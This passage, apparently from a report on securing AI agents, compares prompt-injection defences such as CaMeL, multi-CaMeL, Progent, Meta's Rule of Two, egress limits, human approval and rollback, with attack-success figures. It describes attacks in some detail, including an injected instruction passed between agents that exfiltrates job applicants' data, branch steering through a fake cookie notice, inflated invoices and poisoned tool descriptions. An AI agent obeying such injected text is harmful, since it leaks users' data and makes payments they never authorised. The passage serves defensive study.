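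Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of their five models. Most of these were small models, which may struggle to write a complete program without seeing the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who have the most recent figures (October 2026), studied systems in which one agent hands work to others and found that CaMeL's protection can fail at the handover. In one test with three agents, all running CaMeL, the first fetched information about job applicants from a database and the second wrote a summary of it that included an attacker's instruction. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The theft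 from Grok's cryptocurrency wallet also happened at a handover between agents.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into two parts. One part holds instructions, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool result out of it. The other holds data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model. The table gives the share of those tasks in which the attack succeeded.

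| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The average drop was 13.4 points for the strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

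CaMeL could still benefit a firm using GPT-5.5, even though these results suggest that the firm would lose about an eighth of its tasks and gain nothing. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-Red reliably breaks GPT-5.5 when it can adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against reading the zero as immunity. CaMeL blocks added steps even if the attacker finds a message that deceives the model. But nobody can calculate what that protection is worth to the firm without knowing how often it will face an attacker who can find such a message.

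The drawbacks are much greater for computer-use agents, which work by looking at a screen and clicking, because the planner has to write instructions for screens it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that the planner's programs needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo, and about 40 branches to cover what might appear. The paper's system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test.

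### What a fixed plan cannot stop

An attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a plan for using a website normally includes a step for closing the cookie notice. If an advertisement on the page looks like a cookie notice, the model that reads the screen may report the advertisement's position instead. The agent, still following its plan, then clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and checking with a second model, but attackers could get past both.

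The office assistant has the same weakness with invoices. Suppose a false email from the paper supplier asks for $900 when the firm owes $400. CaMeL allows the payment because the plan includes paying this supplier, the account number comes from the firm's records, and $900 is below the limit. CaMeL also can't ensure that a summary is true. If an email falsely says that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the second model will report Thursday.

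Private data can also leak through the program's choices. If the assistant emails a client only when the firm's balance is low, the client can learn something about the balance from receiving the email, even though the email doesn't mention it. CaMeL's designers demonstrated similar leaks in their own system, and Narisetty and colleagues rate such leaks as a weak point of nearly every comparable design.

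The protection also depends on correct labels. CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, so if a user pastes in a paragraph from a stranger's email, the planner treats it as the user's request. CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions, because the planner needs them to write the program, so a poisoned description can change the plan.

Some requests don't fit the design. The planner can't write a program for "do everything on my to-do list" without reading the list, which may contain a stranger's text. Ma and colleagues found these open-ended requests the most dangerous, so refusing them is safe, but it also makes the assistant much less useful.

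### Rules on individual tool calls

A firm can apply the principle of least privilege without rebuilding its agent. The Progent system checks every tool call against written rules, such as one that allows payments only to listed suppliers and only up to $1,000. It can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires the developer to rewrite the agent.

In its designers' own tests, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% of test cases to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues tested it independently on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it cut the rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote with Progent in mind succeeded in 2.6% of cases, but they describe this as a single small test with one handwritten attack. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini.

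Completion of ordinary tasks fell by at most seven percentage points in Ma and colleagues' tests. ROPE, which allows a sensitive value only if it can be traced to the user, caused no larger a drop and also resisted attacks well, though Ma and some of the same colleagues designed it. Both defences reduced task completion much less than CaMeL did on the models tested.

The right permissions depend on the task, so Progent can have a language model write the rules from the user's request and update them as the agent works. This creates a weak point, because an attacker who influences an update can widen the permissions. Fixed rules written by a person avoid this, but they have to be loose enough for every task the agent might get. Rules that check only the payee and the amount would also let the agent send $900 to a real supplier who is owed $400, if the limit allows it.

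### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025 as a simple test for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work on its own. It needs a person to approve its actions, or some other reliable check.

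The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes changing things as well as sending data out, so it applies to payments and deletions, which the trifecta doesn't cover. The office assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' email, sees the firm's files and makes payments. The firm could split the work between two sessions, one that reads the mail and prepares drafts, and another that never opens the mail and pays from the firm's own list of approved invoices. Someone would have to move invoices from the first session to the second, and would check them then.

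An agent with only two properties can still do harm. One that can't act, for example, may still give its user a false account number to pay. As with the trifecta, the split also fails if the two sessions share a memory. And if stored notes and third-party tool descriptions count as untrusted input, very few useful agents have only two properties.

### Credentials, isolation and outgoing connections

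Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use stolen access. For example, when the user starts a task, a separate service might issue the assistant a token that lets it read mail for 15 minutes. The service has to keep the means of renewal away from the agent, or a thief could steal that too, as in the Salesloft Drift case. A deceived agent can still use whatever access it has at that moment, so a hostile email could cause a payment within the 15 minutes. A long task will also fail partway through if its token expires.

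Isolated execution means running code in a separate environment that has no access to the firm's files, passwords or internal network. It is suitable for skills that contain scripts, and for attachments the agent has to unpack. When Manus ran a program hidden in an email, the damage a criminal could have done depended on what else the server it ran on could reach. Isolation has no effect on a payment the agent makes through its ordinary payment tool. Copying files into the environment also makes it more useful but weakens the protection, because hostile code can read them.

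The firm can also limit outgoing connections to a list of approved addresses, enforced outside the agent's control. This blocks the simplest kind of theft, in which the agent or a malicious script sends data straight to the attacker's server. But the limit has to cover every program that handles the agent's output. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot only wrote a web address, and the employee's software connected to it. The list also has to exclude services where an attacker can open an account, such as file-sharing sites, and the agent's email tool needs its own list of approved recipients. Each restriction will block some genuine work, such as replying to a new customer.

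### Approval by a person

A person who knows what a payment should be can catch a false one that every automatic check has allowed, but she won't check carefully if the agent asks her about everything. The remarks by Dziemian and colleagues on long tool logs and by Huang and colleagues on frequent approvals both point to this problem, but neither shows how many bad actions people approve by mistake.

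Asking the user less often can still be better, because attacks can then make up a larger share of the requests. Suppose the firm pays 600 invoices a year, 60 of them to new accounts, and one of those 60 is false. If the assistant asks about every payment, one request in 600 is an attack. If it asks only about new accounts, one in 60 is, and the user has a tenth as many requests to read. The firm loses a chance to catch a false amount on a familiar account, but a spending limit can cap that loss.

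Approval is most worthwhile for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse and whose details came from an outside source. For the office assistant, these would include paying a new account, sending files to a new recipient, permanently deleting anything, installing a tool or skill, and saving a standing rule to memory. Reading mail and writing drafts don't need approval. CaMeL's labels could help here because they record when an account number came from an email, so the interpreter could require approval only in those cases.

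The approval screen should show the actual account number and where it came from, and the scaffold should take both from the tool call. If the model writes the explanation, an attacker who has deceived the model can make it describe the payment as routine. With an accurate screen, the user can compare the account number with last month's invoice, but she still can't tell from a tool's name and arguments whether its code also does something else.

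### Undoing what the agent did

Rollback limits the harm from attacks that get through. The agent can mark an email as unread again, restore a calendar event or recover a deleted file from a backup, provided the backup is stored where the agent can't delete it. A bank may be able to recall a payment if the firm acts quickly.

Other actions can't be undone. Deleting an email doesn't help once an attacker has read the confidential file it carried. A firm can replace a stolen password, but it can't erase what the thief saw before the change. It also can't reverse a completed cryptocurrency transfer.

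A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. If the scaffold holds outgoing emails for ten minutes and payments to new accounts until the next morning, the firm can cancel them before they go out. But this also delays every genuine message, and it helps only if someone looks during the wait, so it would do little against an attack the user has no reason to suspect.

To reverse a series of actions, the firm needs a complete record of them that the agent can't edit. It also has to clean the agent's memory and remove any hostile tool, or the agent may repeat the damage in its next session.

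### Which defences help against which attacks

The table includes three defences from earlier sections, each aimed at a single attack route: filters on what an agent saves to memory, hashes that reveal a changed tool definition, and scanners for packages and skills.

| Defence | Injected text in tool results | Poisoned memory | Hostile tools and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction ranking and training on attacks | Makes success rarer, but adaptive attackers still get through | Weak against false notes that contain no command | Weak, because descriptions rank with trusted instructions |
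| Input detectors | Block known attacks at a high cost in ordinary work | Catch commands better than false statements | Miss harm done by a tool's code |
| CaMeL and its successors | Block added steps, but can allow false values | Work only if the planner never reads stored notes | Fail if a poisoned description reaches the planner |
| Least privilege and rules on tool calls | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit calls to other tools, but not what the hostile tool's own code does |
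| Rule of Two | Removes one property or adds a check | Helps if stored notes count as untrusted | Helps if tool descriptions count as untrusted |
| Short-lived credentials | Little effect during the session | Little effect | Limit how long a stolen credential works |
| Isolated execution | Contains code that arrives in files | Little effect | Contains scripts and local servers |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Block theft to unapproved addresses | Block theft to unapproved addresses | Can't protect data already sent to a hostile remote server |
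| Human approval | Works if the user reads and knows what to expect | Works if the screen shows where a value came from | Can't show what the code does |
| Rollback | Repairs reversible actions | Must restore the memory too | Works only after someone removes the tool |
| Memory filters | No effect in the first session | Reduce false notes, but miss split attacks | Little effect |
| Hashed definitions | No effect | No effect | Reveal changed descriptions, but not changed code |
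| Package and skill scanning | No effect | No effect | Finds known malware better than hostile instructions |
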